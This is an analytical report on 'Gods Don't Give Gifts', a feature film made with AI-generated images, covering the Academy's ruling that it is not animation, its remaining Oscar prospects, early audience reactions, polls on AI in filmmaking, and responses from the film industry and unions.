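The other doubt is whether AI generated every image. The Daily Front Row's *Jeremy Renner and Yi Zhou Bring The First Animated AI Feature* describes a mix of 2D and 3D animation and a 3D likeness of the fashion designer Diane von Fürstenberg, but doesn't explain how Zhou's team made them. If the team used conventional computer animation for any of this, the film would not qualify. Zhou and the actor Jeremy Renner narrate the film, and some of its music is by Ennio Morricone, but these human contributions are no reason to exclude it, since London's film also has human voices and music.

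### The claim that fits the evidence

The table gives each film's first known showing or release. "Images" means that its makers or reporters described all the images as generated.

| Film | Date | Length | Generated material | Where people could see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Window Seat* | July 2023 | 61 min | Images, voices | No known US theatrical run |
| *Our T2 Remake* | March 2024 | Up to 90 min | Almost everything | One ticketed night in Los Angeles |
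| *DreadClub* | July 2024 | Just under 90 min | Images, voices, sound, music | Streaming, Blu-ray, festivals |
| *Where the Robots Grow* | October 2024 | 88 min | Billed as an AI feature | YouTube |
| *Stardust Future* | December 2025 | 82 min | Images, by its makers' account | Laemmle Glendale, length of run unknown |
| *Hell Grind* | May 2026 | 95 min | Images | Industry events |
| *I'm PoPo* | May 2026 | 64 min | Billed as wholly AI-generated | South Korean theaters |
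| *Dreams of Violets* | June 2026 | 74 min | Images | Tribeca Festival |
| *The Cully Hill Boys* | August 2026 | 110 min | Images | Private premiere in New York |
| *Gods Don't Give Gifts* | December 2026 | 107 min | Images | Laemmle NoHo 7, booked for seven days |

*Gods Don't Give Gifts* is probably not the first fully AI-generated feature in US theaters. At most, these dates support calling it the first one known to have a full week's booking in a US commercial theater. The word "known" is necessary because a schedule showing that *Stardust Future* played in Glendale until 23 December would disprove the claim.

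A wide release would give London a much safer claim, since no earlier AI feature seems to have played in anywhere near 600 American theaters. He may not have long to make it, because the producers of *Critterz*, a cartoon meant to showcase OpenAI's video tools, plan to release it in the first quarter of 2027, according to Bloomberg's *AI Film 'Critterz' Looks for Tech Partner After OpenAI* (2026). But in May they were still looking for a distributor, and for a new AI partner because OpenAI had shut down its video generator, Sora.

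## Why the Academy left it off the animated feature list

The Academy left *Gods Don't Give Gifts* off its list of eligible animated features because its animation committee decided that the film doesn't meet the category's definition of animation, which requires people to create the characters' movement. In this film, a video model generated it. Fable also entered the film in other Oscar categories, where the decision doesn't automatically apply.

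### Entering the category

To compete at the 99th Oscars, a film needs a qualifying release in 2026, and its makers had to submit it by 12 November (Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, 2026). *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 99th Oscars* lists the season's main rule changes, and none concerns the qualifying run, so the conditions for that run are probably those in the previous season's rulebook (Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, 2025).

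Under those rules, the film must show to paying audiences at least three times a day for seven consecutive days, with at least one showing starting between 6 p.m. and 10 p.m. The distributor must also advertise the film in the normal way. Fable's booking in North Hollywood, from 4 to 10 December, is exactly seven days long, so it needs at least 21 showings. If the theater canceled one day, the run would not count for any category.

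A film also becomes ineligible if its makers release it online, on television or on disc before the run, although they may show up to 15% of it. For a 107-minute film, that is about 16 minutes, more than enough for a trailer and the Grimes clip. The limit could disqualify a film that a YouTuber assembled from videos he had already posted, but there is no sign that London did this.

Filmmakers who submit an animated feature must also explain how it qualifies as animation. In its earlier rules for the 96th Oscars, the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences required this only for films that viewers could mistake for live action. The executive committee of the Animation Branch, the Academy's division for people who work in animation, settles any doubts.

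### From the October plan to the November list

In October, Fable planned to support its entry with billboards, screenings for Academy members and a release timed for awards season. Spake predicted that the film would not be nominated, however good it was, because most animators dislike AI too much. Lang (2026) reported in *Oscars 2027* that Animation Branch members can vote on the nominations automatically, while other Academy members have to opt in and watch a minimum number of the films. Fable was therefore seeking votes from the people with the most reason to object to its methods.

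On 23 November the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences published *99th Academy Awards Eligible for Consideration in the Animated Feature Film Category*, a list of 38 films from which voters will choose five nominees. The list is three films longer than the previous record, set a year earlier. It includes *Toy Story 5* and the stop-motion *Wildwood*, but not *Gods Don't Give Gifts*. Cartoon Contender's *2027 Oscars* (2026), also by Spake, relayed an IndieWire report that the Animation Branch had rejected the film because it did not meet the definition of animation.

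The December opening doesn't explain the omission. Some of the 38 films still needed a qualifying release when the list came out, according to Inquisitr's *Academy lists Toy Story 5 among record 38 animated Oscar contenders* (2026). Under the 2025 rules, a film that opened after the submission deadline could still enter if its makers sent the theater's confirmation of the booking.

### The definition of animation

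Spake quoted the definition of an animated film from the rules for the 99th Oscars. Characters or objects receive "the illusion of life by having movement created for them, by any human means". At least 75% of the running time, excluding credits, must include animation of the main subject or subjects.

The 2025 rulebook has the same wording, followed by a comparison with live action. In a live-action film, the crucial movement is "captured at speed", meaning a camera records it as it happens. Animation is "the craft of human creation and manipulation of images", which draws a performance out of inanimate objects. This sentence is probably still in the rules, since Inquisitr said in December that they define animation as a human craft.

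The emphasis on human means is recent. In the rules for the 97th Oscars, the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences (2024) defined animation by the use of a "frame-by-frame technique" and listed computer animation as an example. London's film might have failed that test too, because a video model works on all the frames of a clip together. The newer definition allows any technique as long as it is human. The 2025 rulebook also contained a general clause on generative AI, so its drafters may well have had AI in mind when they chose the word "human". But the animation category's own rules never mention AI, as Spake complained before the ruling.

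### Who created the movement

London's film meets most of the definition. It has characters who appear to be alive, and nobody filmed them moving. The film's eligibility depends on whether a person created their movement.

The crew's working method, in which it planned each shot, recorded the voices, wrote a prompt and chose among the results, divides the work roughly as follows:

| Movement | What people did | What produced it |
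|---|---|---|
| A character's walk | Planned where the character goes, chose a version | Video model |
| A gesture or glance | Decided what the character wants, rejected mistimed versions | Video model |
| Lips during speech | Recorded the line, which set the timing | Video model, possibly with lip-sync software |
| The camera's path | Planned it in advance | Video model |
| Hair, clothing and crowds | Accepted or rejected the result | Video model |
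| Cuts between shots | Chose where each shot starts and ends | Editor |

People influenced every kind of movement in the table, but only the editor produced a result directly. Cutting a shot changes when the audience sees a gesture without changing the gesture.

A count of the frames shows how much the model contributes. In the method London used on *The Patchwright*, the crew composes the first frame and the model generates the rest. At the usual 24 frames per second, a four-second shot has:

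4 × 24 = 96 frames

London's crew composes one of the shot's 96 frames, and the model generates the other 95. An animator who makes a new drawing for every other frame would make 48 drawings for the same shot. These counts don't fairly measure effort, since the crew may spend days on the first frame and go through many versions of the clip. But the definition concerns who creates the movement, and a single still image contains no movement.

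### Tool or animator

According to El Khyat (2026) in *An Ai-generated movie has been excluded from the Oscar race*, the producer, Edward Saatchi, argues that AI was a creative tool and did not replace human creativity. El Khyat writes that 30 to 35 people were involved, including voice actors and a composer. Spake found crew members credited as animation leads, visual leads and designers, and wondered before the ruling whether their work would count as human means.

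The size of the crew is weak evidence that the film is animated, since a live-action film can also employ hundreds of people. The voices and music are weak evidence too, because the definition of animation is about movement.

Saatchi could make a better case by comparing London with other directors of animated films, who seldom move the characters themselves. A director at Pixar might ask for a more nervous glance, then reject the new version because the eyes move too early. London's crew does much the same. If giving instructions and choosing among the results makes the Pixar director an author of the glance, it is hard to see why it doesn't make London an author too.

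He is probably the film's author, but authoring a film is different from animating it. The Pixar film qualifies because an animator moved the eyes after the director asked. In London's film, the model did the animator's work. Saatchi's description of AI as a tool works only if somebody used it to create the movement, and the best candidates are the people who wrote the prompts and chose the clips. Choosing clips can take great skill, but it doesn't create the movement in them, just as a photographer who prints one of her 500 pictures of a dancer hasn't created the dance.

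Under the committee's reading, the word "human" also excludes more films. If writing a prompt and choosing among the results were enough, almost any video that a person generated would count as animation by human means. The definition would then exclude only films that an AI system made without supervision, which are unlikely to have been the main concern in 2025.

The makers' complaint that the rules were vague is fairer. The rules didn't specify how much control a person needs over a movement to have created it. In ordinary computer animation, an animator sets a character's main poses and the software calculates the positions in between. If a crew drew a pose for every half second of a film and a generative model filled the gaps, their method would be much closer to Pixar's than to London's, but the ruling gives little indication of whether the film would qualify.

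### Motion capture, tracing and simulation

The Academy has accepted many earlier animated films in which machines produced some of the movement. Comparing this decision with its treatment of motion capture, tracing and simulation can help show whether it is being consistent.

*Happy Feet*, which won the animated feature Oscar in 2007, used motion capture to give its penguins a real dancer's tap steps. The Academy later added a sentence to its definition, which Cartoon Brew quoted: "Motion capture by itself is not an animation technique." That position remained in the rules for the 97th Oscars, so artists had to do more than transfer a recording to a digital character. The 2025 definition no longer mentions motion capture, but an unaltered recording would still be movement captured at speed.

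Motion capture therefore has a human source of movement that London's film lacks, and the Academy still did not consider it sufficient. This makes the exclusion of generated movement look less like special hostility to AI. Motion capture fails because it resembles live action. London's film avoids that objection because nobody performed its characters in front of a camera, but it still needs a human source of movement.

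A closer dispute involved rotoscoping, or tracing over live footage. Richard Linklater made *Apollo 10½: A Space Age Childhood* (2022) partly by filming actors and having artists draw over the images. Cartoon Brew's *Filmmakers React As Academy Claims ‘Apollo 10 1/2’ Isn’t An Animated Film* reported that the Academy rejected it because of its "extensive use" of live-action footage. The filmmakers replied that less than 20% of the film used rotoscoping, and only for the characters' outlines. The Austin Chronicle pointed out that they hadn't traced their young star's Moon scenes from footage shot there.

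The Academy reversed its decision after reviewing background material from the filmmakers. It also accepted *Marcel the Shell with Shoes On* and *Eternal Spring* in the same statement, which GamesRadar+'s *After being rejected by the Academy, Richard Linklater's Apollo 10 ½* quoted. The case shows that the committee will listen to filmmakers explain how they made a film. It is a weaker precedent for London than it seems, because Linklater's artists drew the characters, whatever they used as a guide.

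Computer simulation is the best comparison for Fable. To make a character's cape blow in the wind, an artist usually sets the weight of the cloth and the strength of the wind, and software calculates how the cape moves, so nobody decides the shape of every fold. The artist may rerun the simulation with different settings until it looks right, which seems a lot like London's crew rerunning a prompt.

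The definition has no separate rule for simulation, and films can use a lot of it because the 75% requirement applies to the main subjects. An animator normally creates a character's performance and lets software move the character's cape, while London's crew left the performance to software too. The animator can also control the cape more predictably than London's crew can control a generated clip. But a film whose main characters moved entirely by simulation would be hard to classify under the current wording.

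The rules also leave room for films that use AI less. Spake gave the example of Pixar's *Elemental*, whose makers used a machine learning method called neural style transfer for the look of its fire characters. The method was not generative AI, and it affected the characters' appearance more than their acting. The 75% rule might permit more. If people animated the main characters in 75 minutes of a film that runs for 100 minutes without credits, the other 25 could presumably contain generated movement. The committee has long applied the same percentage to films that mix animation and live action. It rejected *The Smurfs* and *Yogi Bear* on that ground but accepted *Coyote vs. Acme* this year.

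### The general rules on AI

The Academy doesn't ban generative AI. Under its general rules, AI and other digital tools "neither help nor harm the chances of achieving a nomination", and voters should consider how far "a human was at the heart of the creative authorship". This season the Academy gave itself the right to request more information about how filmmakers used generative AI and what people contributed.

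Two categories have stricter rules:

- In acting, the role must appear in the film's legal billing, the official list of credits, and must be "demonstrably performed by humans with their consent".
- In writing, a person must have written the screenplay, and the legal billing must include an explicit screenwriting credit, according to the text of the rule in Disassociated's *Only films with human actors, writers, will be eligible for Oscar nomination*.

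TheWrap's *Oscars Rule Changes Ban AI Actors and Overhaul International Submission Process* described the acting rule as bad news for the synthetic performer Tilly Norwood. Other writers stressed how much the Academy still allowed. Binns and Thomas (2026), in *Most mainstream films already use AI*, noted that the Academy had left voters to judge whether people drove a film's creative direction. Creative Bloq's *Does the Oscars' AI ban really mean anything?* concluded that generative AI did not seem to disqualify a film from the animated feature category.

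That conclusion was reasonable in May, when the announced changes covered acting and writing but included no AI rule for animation. In November the committee reached its decision without such a rule, by applying a definition already in the rules. The general rules seem to forbid harming a film's chances because of a tool, so Fable could object to the decision. But those rules cover how voters judge a nomination, and a film has to fit the category before anyone can vote for it there, even if the tools used to make it are acceptable.

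### The categories still open

The ruling means that London's film isn't animation under the Academy's definitions, and it isn't live action either, because no camera captured its characters' movement. Most Oscar categories, however, don't require a film to be one or the other.

El Khyat reported that Fable also entered the film for best director, adapted screenplay and visual effects. The AI rule doesn't appear to disqualify the screenplay entry, because London and Jacob Batchelor wrote the script. Fable presumably entered it as an adaptation because it draws on London's earlier shorts.

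The visual effects category will test Saatchi's argument more directly because it rewards skill in making images. London calls his method a new form of CGI, and voters could decide either that it took great skill or that the model did the work. The Academy has scheduled its visual effects voting event for 8 to 10 January, so effects specialists may judge the film before its wide release.

The directing category has no special AI rule, and it fits London's job better than the animation category does, because he chose the actors, the designs and the shots, as directors do. It is unclear whether enough members will vote for a director whose cast never appeared on a set.

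The acting categories are harder to predict, though there is no report that Fable entered anyone. Grimes performed her lines but not her character's movements, and Popular AI noted that the animation ruling doesn't settle how the Academy would assess such a role. The 2025 rules exclude a performance if another actor has dubbed all the dialogue, but they contain no equivalent rule for an actor who supplies only the voice. Voice actors in conventional animation also supply only the voice, and none of them has ever received an acting nomination for that work.

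### The planned appeal

London and Saatchi said in November that they would appeal, and Fable planned to continue its awards campaign in the meantime. It is unclear what form an appeal could take, because under the Academy's 2025 rulebook, "No appeals are permitted." If that rule is still in force, Fable can only ask the committee to reconsider or hope for intervention by the Academy's awards committee, which can make decisions to keep the categories consistent.

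The makers of *Apollo 10½* got the Academy to reverse its decision in 2022, and Cartoon Brew quoted the animation studio Minnow Mountain's announcement that "our appeal was successful". But they could tell the committee that it had overestimated the amount of traced footage. Fable can't point to a similar mistake, because everyone agrees that a model generated the images. It has to persuade the committee to read "human means" differently, or produce evidence that its crew controlled the characters' movements far more closely than the public accounts suggest.

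On 4 December, the day the film opened, Inquisitr still described it as ineligible and mentioned no result of an appeal. Under the 2025 rules, a film submitted in any category one year cannot compete in a later year, so a more favorable definition next year would benefit London's next film but probably not this one.

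## What audiences and critics have said

Camp found no reviews by professional critics on 6 December 2026, two days after *Gods Don't Give Gifts* opened. The three audience members he quoted disagreed about almost everything except the story. All other published opinion of the film's quality is based on the trailer, a clip or London's earlier work.

### Opinions from before the opening

On 12 October, Krajewski (2026) wrote in *Gods Don’t Give Gifts to nowe science fiction, za które odpowiada AI*, on the Polish site gram.pl, that the film had become more popular since the trailer appeared. But Stereogum's Breihan found it incomprehensible.

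His complaint about the trailer is weak evidence about the feature. A trailer that cuts four stories into two minutes will probably seem disjointed even if each story is clear. Praise for the trailer would also be weak evidence, because trailers suit generated video. The editor can pick the most striking shots, and no character has to hold a conversation or change her mind, so viewers see little of the story and acting, the parts of an AI film most likely to go wrong.

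London's shorts have a large and enthusiastic following, and PJ called *The Patchwright* a masterpiece. But that film is less than a fifth as long as the feature.

Cheng wrote a month before the opening that the film could be a test case for how receptive audiences are to AI-generated movies. It is an odd one, since many of the first ticket buyers will already be fans of London's AI videos. A studio couldn't learn much from a good turnout among them about how other people would respond.

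### The first audience comments

The three comments Camp quoted came from the film's page on Rotten Tomatoes, a site that collects reviews by critics and the public. He didn't say how many others there were, so it is unclear whether these three are typical.

One viewer hated the film: "Boring, bad visuals, poor script writing, absence of logic." Another called it bold and unsettling, and said the voice actors and the work put into each character and scene created "a real connection". The third called it "Not a bad film but a boring movie", and found it mostly beautiful to look at but the story so thin that the reviewer felt sleepy.

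The third comment is the most useful because its writer claims to love AI content, so hostility to the technology can't easily explain the writer's boredom. The comment also separates the images from the story, which the other two don't really do. The admirer spends part of the comment arguing with people who call the film "AI slop", and the first viewer's demand that the makers never do this again could be aimed at this film or at AI films generally.

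Two of the three commenters found the film boring, and two liked at least some of what the crew had made. One was hostile about the images, and another admired them. There are too few comments to give a meaningful percentage.

Camp warned that no one can know whether these people attended. Rotten Tomatoes can verify some reviewers' ticket purchases, but it also accepts comments from people whose purchases it hasn't checked, so anyone with an account and a strong opinion about AI could comment without seeing the film. Only one theater was showing it. Assuming, as before, 100 seats and five showings a day, at most 1,500 people could have bought tickets for the first three days. Friends of the crew and film industry workers could easily make up a large share of such a small audience.

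After the Academy's ruling, Saatchi said he was excited for people to watch the film and "be moved emotionally in the cinema". One of the three commenters said it had moved them, and another said they had nearly fallen asleep.

Camp expects critics to review the film when it opens widely on 22 January. Many publications have little reason to review a film playing for one week in one theater, so the lack of reviews so far does not indicate how good it is.

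### What people say they would accept

Polls give a better picture of the wider public, though none asked about this film. YouGov's *AI and Filmmaking* (2025) came closest, asking people whether they found various uses of AI in making a movie acceptable or unacceptable. YouGov surveyed 1,106 adult US citizens from its online panel between 2 and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of four percentage points.

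A third of people surveyed found it acceptable to use AI to generate all of a film's visuals and sound from a human-written script, while 42% found it unacceptable and a quarter weren't sure. London's film uses less AI than that, because people supplied the voices, music and some of the sound effects.

Other answers in the same survey show how much depends on the description:

| Use of AI | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Not sure |
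|---|---|---|---|
| Generating visual effects | 61% | 21% | 18% |
| Generating all visuals and sound from a human-written script | 33% | 42% | 25% |
| Making an entire movie without human actors or writers | 18% | 63% | 19% |
| Replacing all actors with AI-generated characters | 11% | 75% | 14% |

London's film could fit the first, second or fourth description, depending on who describes it. He calls his method a new form of CGI, which sounds like visual effects, the most popular use in the table. An opponent could argue, with some justification, that the film has no actors on screen, which would put it in the least popular group. The poll suggests that London has a practical reason to prefer his description, though it doesn't show which one is fair.

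Younger adults were the most opposed. Among people aged 18 to 29, 23% accepted generating all the visuals and sound, and 55% didn't. Among those aged 65 and over, 45% accepted it and 33% didn't. These groups had 283 and 218 people, so their percentages are less certain than the national ones, but the 22-point gap in acceptance is too large to put down to chance.

Young people didn't object to every use of AI. They were more willing than the oldest group to let filmmakers use it to make an actor look younger (46% to 31%). They may have minded this use less because it starts with an actor's own performance. They were also much more likely to think they could spot an AI-generated character in a live-action film (61% to 22%). People who expect to notice the AI may also expect it to spoil the film.

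People who find AI acceptable in a film may still not want to watch it. When YouGov asked how an AI-generated character would affect people's interest in a live-action film, 53% said it would decrease it and only 6% said it would increase it. The gap between the youngest and oldest adults nearly disappeared on this question, with 59% of the youngest and 53% of the oldest saying they would be less interested. People aged 30 to 44 were the least put off, at 44%. London's film isn't live action, though, and one artificial character among real actors might bother people more than a fully generated world.

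The research company Luminate found a different age pattern when it asked about interest directly. Its report *How U.S. Audiences Feel About Gen AI in Entertainment Content* (2026) gives net interest, the share of people who are more interested in something made with AI minus the share who are less interested. People aged 55 and over were the most negative about AI in films, television, music, social media and games. Teenagers aged 13 to 17 were positive about it in all five. For films and television with AI-written scripts, teenagers' net interest was 58 points higher than that of people aged 18 to 24.

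The two surveys are compatible, because a retired viewer may see nothing wrong with an AI film and still not want to watch one. The questions also differ, since Luminate asked about scripts written by AI and a human wrote the script for London's film. Luminate published these results without a sample size, which matters most for the 58-point gap, because small age groups can produce large differences by chance.

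If the teenagers' enthusiasm is real, the film's R rating is unfortunate for Fable because it restricts the age group that likes AI entertainment most. The 18-to-24-year-olds, who can go alone, are much less keen.

The film could still do very well even if most people disapprove of it or have never heard of it. *Iron Lung* sold an estimated 1.38 million tickets in its first weekend, equal to roughly half of one percent of the US adult population. The polls are more worrying for an exhibitor who hopes ordinary moviegoers will fill the seats London's fans leave empty.

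### How an AI label affects opinion

Some people may dislike a work simply because they know AI made it. In a Pew Research Center survey of Americans, 66% of adults under 30 said they would like a painting less if they found out that AI had made it, compared with 36% of those aged 65 and over. For a song, the figures were 53% and 26%. The age pattern matches YouGov's, but respondents were predicting their own reactions, which people often do poorly.

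In *Humans versus AI*, Bellaiche and colleagues (2023) showed people AI-generated paintings, each randomly labeled as the work of a human or of AI. People rated the paintings higher for liking, beauty, profundity and worth when they were labeled as human-made. Because the labels were random, the paintings themselves can't explain the difference in ratings.

In a second study, the label's effect on how much people liked a picture and how beautiful they found it varied with how much of a story they saw in it and how much effort they thought it had taken. This gives some support to London's frequent mentions of his crew's long hours. But people can judge a painting in seconds, while viewers of a 107-minute film have time to overcome a bad first impression or confirm it. The experiment would also be hard to repeat with *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, because most potential viewers have learned from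 its publicity how London made it.

That makes the hostile comments hard to interpret. A viewer who complained of "bad visuals" may have described the film fairly, or might have judged the same images more kindly without knowing they were AI-generated. The label may also help London, since some of his fans value AI art for its own sake and may forgive a weak scene because of how he made it.

### The Lennon documentary at Cannes

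Professional critics had already reviewed a prominent film with AI-generated images, Steven Soderbergh's documentary *John Lennon: The Last Interview*, which premiered at Cannes in May 2026. It is built on a radio interview that Lennon and Yoko Ono gave on 8 December 1980, hours before his murder. Particle.news' *Soderbergh’s John Lennon Documentary Premieres at Cannes to Mixed Reviews*, a news aggregator's summary, says that Soderbergh cut about 165 minutes of tape and added more than 1,000 photographs and clips.

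He used AI when the couple turned philosophical and there was nothing obvious to show. By his account, images made with Meta's tools fill about 10% of the 97-minute film. RogerEbert.com's review, *John Lennon*, describes a baby walking through a misty hallway and a caveman winking by a fire, and says such images almost always look "bogus and wrong".

Several reviews focused mainly on those ten minutes. Screen Daily's *Uneven Cannes Special Screening* (2026) found much poignancy in the interview but "egregious AI-created visual ugliness" on screen. The A.V. Club's *Ruin a Beatles documentary with AI?* (2026) was harsher.

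Other critics minded the AI sequences less. Rolling Stone UK (2026) thought a few of them looked out of place but otherwise recommended the film. TheWrap's review of *John Lennon* (2026) argued that the documentary would have been notable however Soderbergh had made it, for its intimate view of Lennon's state of mind. *Cannes 2026* (2026), an article on Documentary.org, said critics had "promptly savaged" the film, which is true of some but leaves out the friendlier reviews.

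*Gods Don't Give Gifts* has about 11 times as much generated footage as the documentary, but it won't necessarily fare worse. The documentary showed its AI images alongside real photographs of Lennon and Ono, so viewers could resent every generated minute as time they might have spent looking at the couple. London's film has no real footage to compare with its generated images. Its people are also strange by design, so images that would look wrong in a documentary may suit its story about body transfer.

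Critics who disliked Soderbergh's images could still enjoy Lennon's conversation. If critics dislike London's images, the script and the voices will have to make up for them, but two of the first three commenters complained about the script or the story.

### *Sanxingdui* in Chinese theaters

The best evidence on ticket sales comes from *Sanxingdui*, the Chinese AI feature that regulators licensed in the spring and Bona Film Group released on 23 October 2026. English-language reports give it the subtitle *Future Past* or *Future Memories*. In the film, an archaeologist must save a future world that AI has enslaved.

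The film failed badly at the box office. It took about $180,000 in its first four days (Ganglani, 2026, *China's first AI-generated film to get a theatrical release flops*) and had reached 1.42 million yuan, or $213,000, by 29 October (Chen, 2026, *Chinese and Elon Musk-linked AI films stumble at box office*). After three weeks the total was only about 1.8 million yuan, or $270,000 (TechSpot, 2026, *China's first fully AI-generated movie flops at the box office*, citing the *South China Morning Post*), so about two-thirds of the money came in the first four days.

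By the end of the first week, theaters were filling 0.2% of their seats, which is one person for every five showings in a 100-seat theater.

The size of the loss depends on the budget, and reports of the budget differ. Ganglani gives $1.5 million, about 10 million yuan at the exchange rate in Chen's article. Chen puts the cost at tens of millions of yuan and says the film had recovered less than a tenth of it, which would require a budget above 14.2 million yuan. Even with the lower budget, three weeks of sales covered only 18% of the cost, before theaters took their share. TechSpot says those sales didn't cover the fees for generating the film.

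Viewers complained about the story as well as the images. A Beijing moviegoer told Chen that seeing an AI film in a theater was a novelty, but that the film had a heavy "AI flavor" and a scattered plot. One user on the social media platform Xiaohongshu wrote that the film had "totally traumatized" them. Another was enthusiastic, but more about how cheaply AI lets people tell stories than about the film itself.

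*Sanxingdui* is an imperfect guide to London's prospects. TechSpot reports that Bona made it without actors, whereas London's characters have human voices, which his admirer on Rotten Tomatoes singled out. London also has an audience that already knows his fictional world. And *Sanxingdui* came out in a bad year for Chinese theaters, where revenue over the first ten months was 30% lower than in 2025, although a weak market can't explain nearly empty screenings.

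London's film may also benefit from being an anthology. Feng Anrong, a director who runs an AI production studio, told Chen that *Sanxingdui* had loosely connected plot points and couldn't hold people's interest. Chen argues that a short video can get by on striking images, while a feature needs consistent characters and careful pacing. An anthology partly avoids this problem because each story is short. If London's four stories are equally long, each lasts less than 27 minutes, not much longer than *The Patchwright*. Still, the sleepy viewer in North Hollywood is a reason to doubt that this was enough to hold people's interest.

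Chen's article also covers the first episode of *The Odyssey*, a seven-minute AI film from Elon Musk's company xAI, which some foreign media called "soulless slop". The article appeared in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with an obvious interest in pairing a Chinese failure with an American one. Still, the episode was short and free on X, much like London's early work, and its poor reception suggests that London's following owes something to his own taste and ideas.

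The most relevant warning for London is that people used to watching AI video on their phones may not pay to see it in a theater. Ganglani reports that AI was used to generate more than 95% of the roughly 120,000 microdramas, phone serials with very short episodes, released in China in the first quarter of 2026. Michael Berry, a professor at the University of California, suggested that *Sanxingdui* may have failed because Chinese viewers see AI content as cheap phone entertainment and are unwilling to buy a theater ticket for it. Stanley Rosen, who studies Chinese film at the University of Southern California, thinks AI features may find a home on streaming services instead. London's followers also got to know his work through free videos on their phones.

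## How the film industry has responded

Few people in the film industry have spoken on the record about *Gods Don't Give Gifts*. The firmest responses have come from the Academy's animation committee, which refused to treat the film as animation, and from the theater chains that have said they will show it. The unions' best-known statements on AI concern other productions, and the biggest argument of the autumn was about a David Fincher film.

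### Comments on this film and its director

The most prominent filmmaker linked to London's work is Daniel Kwan, who co-directed *Everything Everywhere All at Once*. Inquisitr's *AI film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts' opens in Los Angeles theater* (2026) counts him among London's fans but doesn't quote him on the feature. Kwan also wants rules for AI tools, and in December 2025 he helped found the Creators Coalition on AI, a group of film workers whose aims include consent and payment for training data and protection for jobs.

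Steven Zeitchik, who edits technology and politics coverage at The Hollywood Reporter, said in CBS News' report on the opening that he thought filmmaking was moving from a human wielding a tool toward "maybe the machine driving the train". He said society must decide where that is acceptable. He covers the industry and doesn't make films, so his comment is poor evidence of what filmmakers think.

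It is unclear whether any major studio has made London an offer. Fable produced the film and is releasing it, so no studio has had to take a public position. Studios have reason to be interested in a director with a large following and a small crew, and Cheng reported that studios increasingly use AI. But a studio that wants cheaper effects may have no interest in a film marketed as AI-generated.

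London seems to have expected hostility. He told The Hollywood Reporter that "most AI stuff is going to be really bad" and compared it to the bad music on SoundCloud, where anyone can upload a track. He also said the irony was intentional and that the film takes arguments against AI "to the extreme". The street preacher makes those arguments on screen, though critics may not feel that exaggerating their case answers it.

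### The dispute over David Fincher

Fincher made *The Further Mis-Adventures of Cliff Booth* for Netflix from a script by Quentin Tarantino. It has no known connection to London's film, and the complaints about it began on 19 November, two weeks before London's film opened.

Landymore (2026) reports in *David Fincher’s New Movie Is Apparently Stuffed With AI* that early viewers said Fincher's film was full of careless AI imagery. Patrick Tomasso, a filmmaker and critic with a large YouTube following, listed faces that changed mid-scene, garbled fine lines, and generated signs, fire and traffic. He also thought AI had replaced some actors' whole bodies. The film's other critics included someone who claimed to work in visual effects.

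Fincher defends AI as a way to get more control. In a podcast interview quoted in *David Fincher Considers Ending Career After Setting His Reputation on Fire* (Landymore, 2026), he said, "I won't misfocus in AI," and that he could keep a hair from crossing an actor's eye. He also said this could be his last film, but he gave his age and changing priorities as reasons, so the headline's link to the backlash is Landymore's inference. *David Fincher Details His Vision for AI Filmmaking* (Welch, 2026) described that vision as still "based on real human beings".

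London's account of the technology is almost the opposite of Fincher's. He compares it to wet clay that nobody fully controls. Fincher uses it to correct footage of actors, so he can check the result against what the camera recorded, while London has no original to check against. Both seem to have the same problem with faces, if Tomasso is right about what he saw.

The dispute suggests that disclosure matters to audiences. People who buy a ticket to a Fincher film expect to see the actors' own performances, and some felt cheated. London's film avoids that complaint because its publicity is mostly about AI, but this also makes it an easy target for people who object to all generated images.

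Darren Aronofsky, the director of *Black Swan*, makes a more general case for AI. In Vanity Fair's *The Elephant in the Room* (2025), he said filmmakers could fear the technology and fight it, or work out how to use it "to tell different types of stories". He runs an AI production venture that works with Google DeepMind, so he has an interest in the outcome. According to the same article, many people in Hollywood strongly oppose any concession to AI.

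### What the unions have said

SAG-AFTRA does not appear to have commented on London's film. It is unclear whether the Animation Guild or the Directors Guild of America has done so.

SAG-AFTRA's general position is clearer. In September 2025, responding to the synthetic performer Tilly Norwood, the union opposed "the replacement of human performers by synthetics" and accused such productions of using stolen performances to put actors out of work (Bloomberg, *AI-Generated Actress Draws a Rebuke From Actors Union*, 2025). Norwood's creator, Eline van der Velden, called AI "a new paintbrush". London makes much the same argument in describing AI as a new form of CGI.

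Sean Astin, the union's president, told the Los Angeles Times that performers need to know about any use of their work, give permission for it and have a chance to bargain. London's treatment of Grimes meets the first two conditions, at least for her likeness, and she presumably could have asked for money. The actors who recorded the other voices also knew what the recordings were for. But Astin was also talking about the performances that developers use to build their models, and nobody has shown that those performers agreed to that use.

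Outside its contracts, the union has also endorsed SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the most advanced AI models, and organized against a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, according to Understanding AI's *An AI “tsunami” is coming for Hollywood*. People who oppose a synthetic actress don't necessarily oppose AI films. The actress Natasha Lyonne called for a boycott of any agency that signed Norwood, but she also co-founded Asteria, a studio that makes films with AI.

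The Directors Guild's 2023 contract with the studios stated that generative AI cannot take over its members' duties. London directed his own film, which seems consistent with the spirit of that clause. The Animation Guild has more reason to object, since its members include the people who normally create a character's movement.

### Whether a small crew takes other people's jobs

London made the film with about 31 people, while an effects-heavy studio film often credits hundreds. His critics see the difference as lost jobs. London replies that any other method would have been prohibitively expensive, so nobody would have hired those people anyway.

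His reply depends on how likely a conventional version was. Suppose, as an invented example, that it would have employed 300 people. London's version employs 31, so the two have the same expected number of jobs when the chance of making the conventional version is:

31 ÷ 300 ≈ 10%

His film probably added work if the chance was lower than that and reduced it if the chance was higher. This calculation ignores how long each person worked and how much they earned. Even so, London's argument is fairly strong for this film, because few investors would pay for hundreds of people to make an R-rated anthology by a director with no previous feature.

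The argument is much weaker as a defense of AI filmmaking in general. Netflix would very likely have made a Fincher film with or without AI, so if software generated its signs and traffic, it may have replaced someone who would otherwise have done that work. London's film could also reduce employment indirectly if it makes a profit, because an investor who would have paid for a crew of 300 on another project may ask why 31 people aren't enough.

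Neither the film's budget nor a detailed bid from a conventional studio for the same script is public. Such a bid would do much to settle the argument about the film, because people could compare it with Fable's costs and with what investors usually risk on a first feature.

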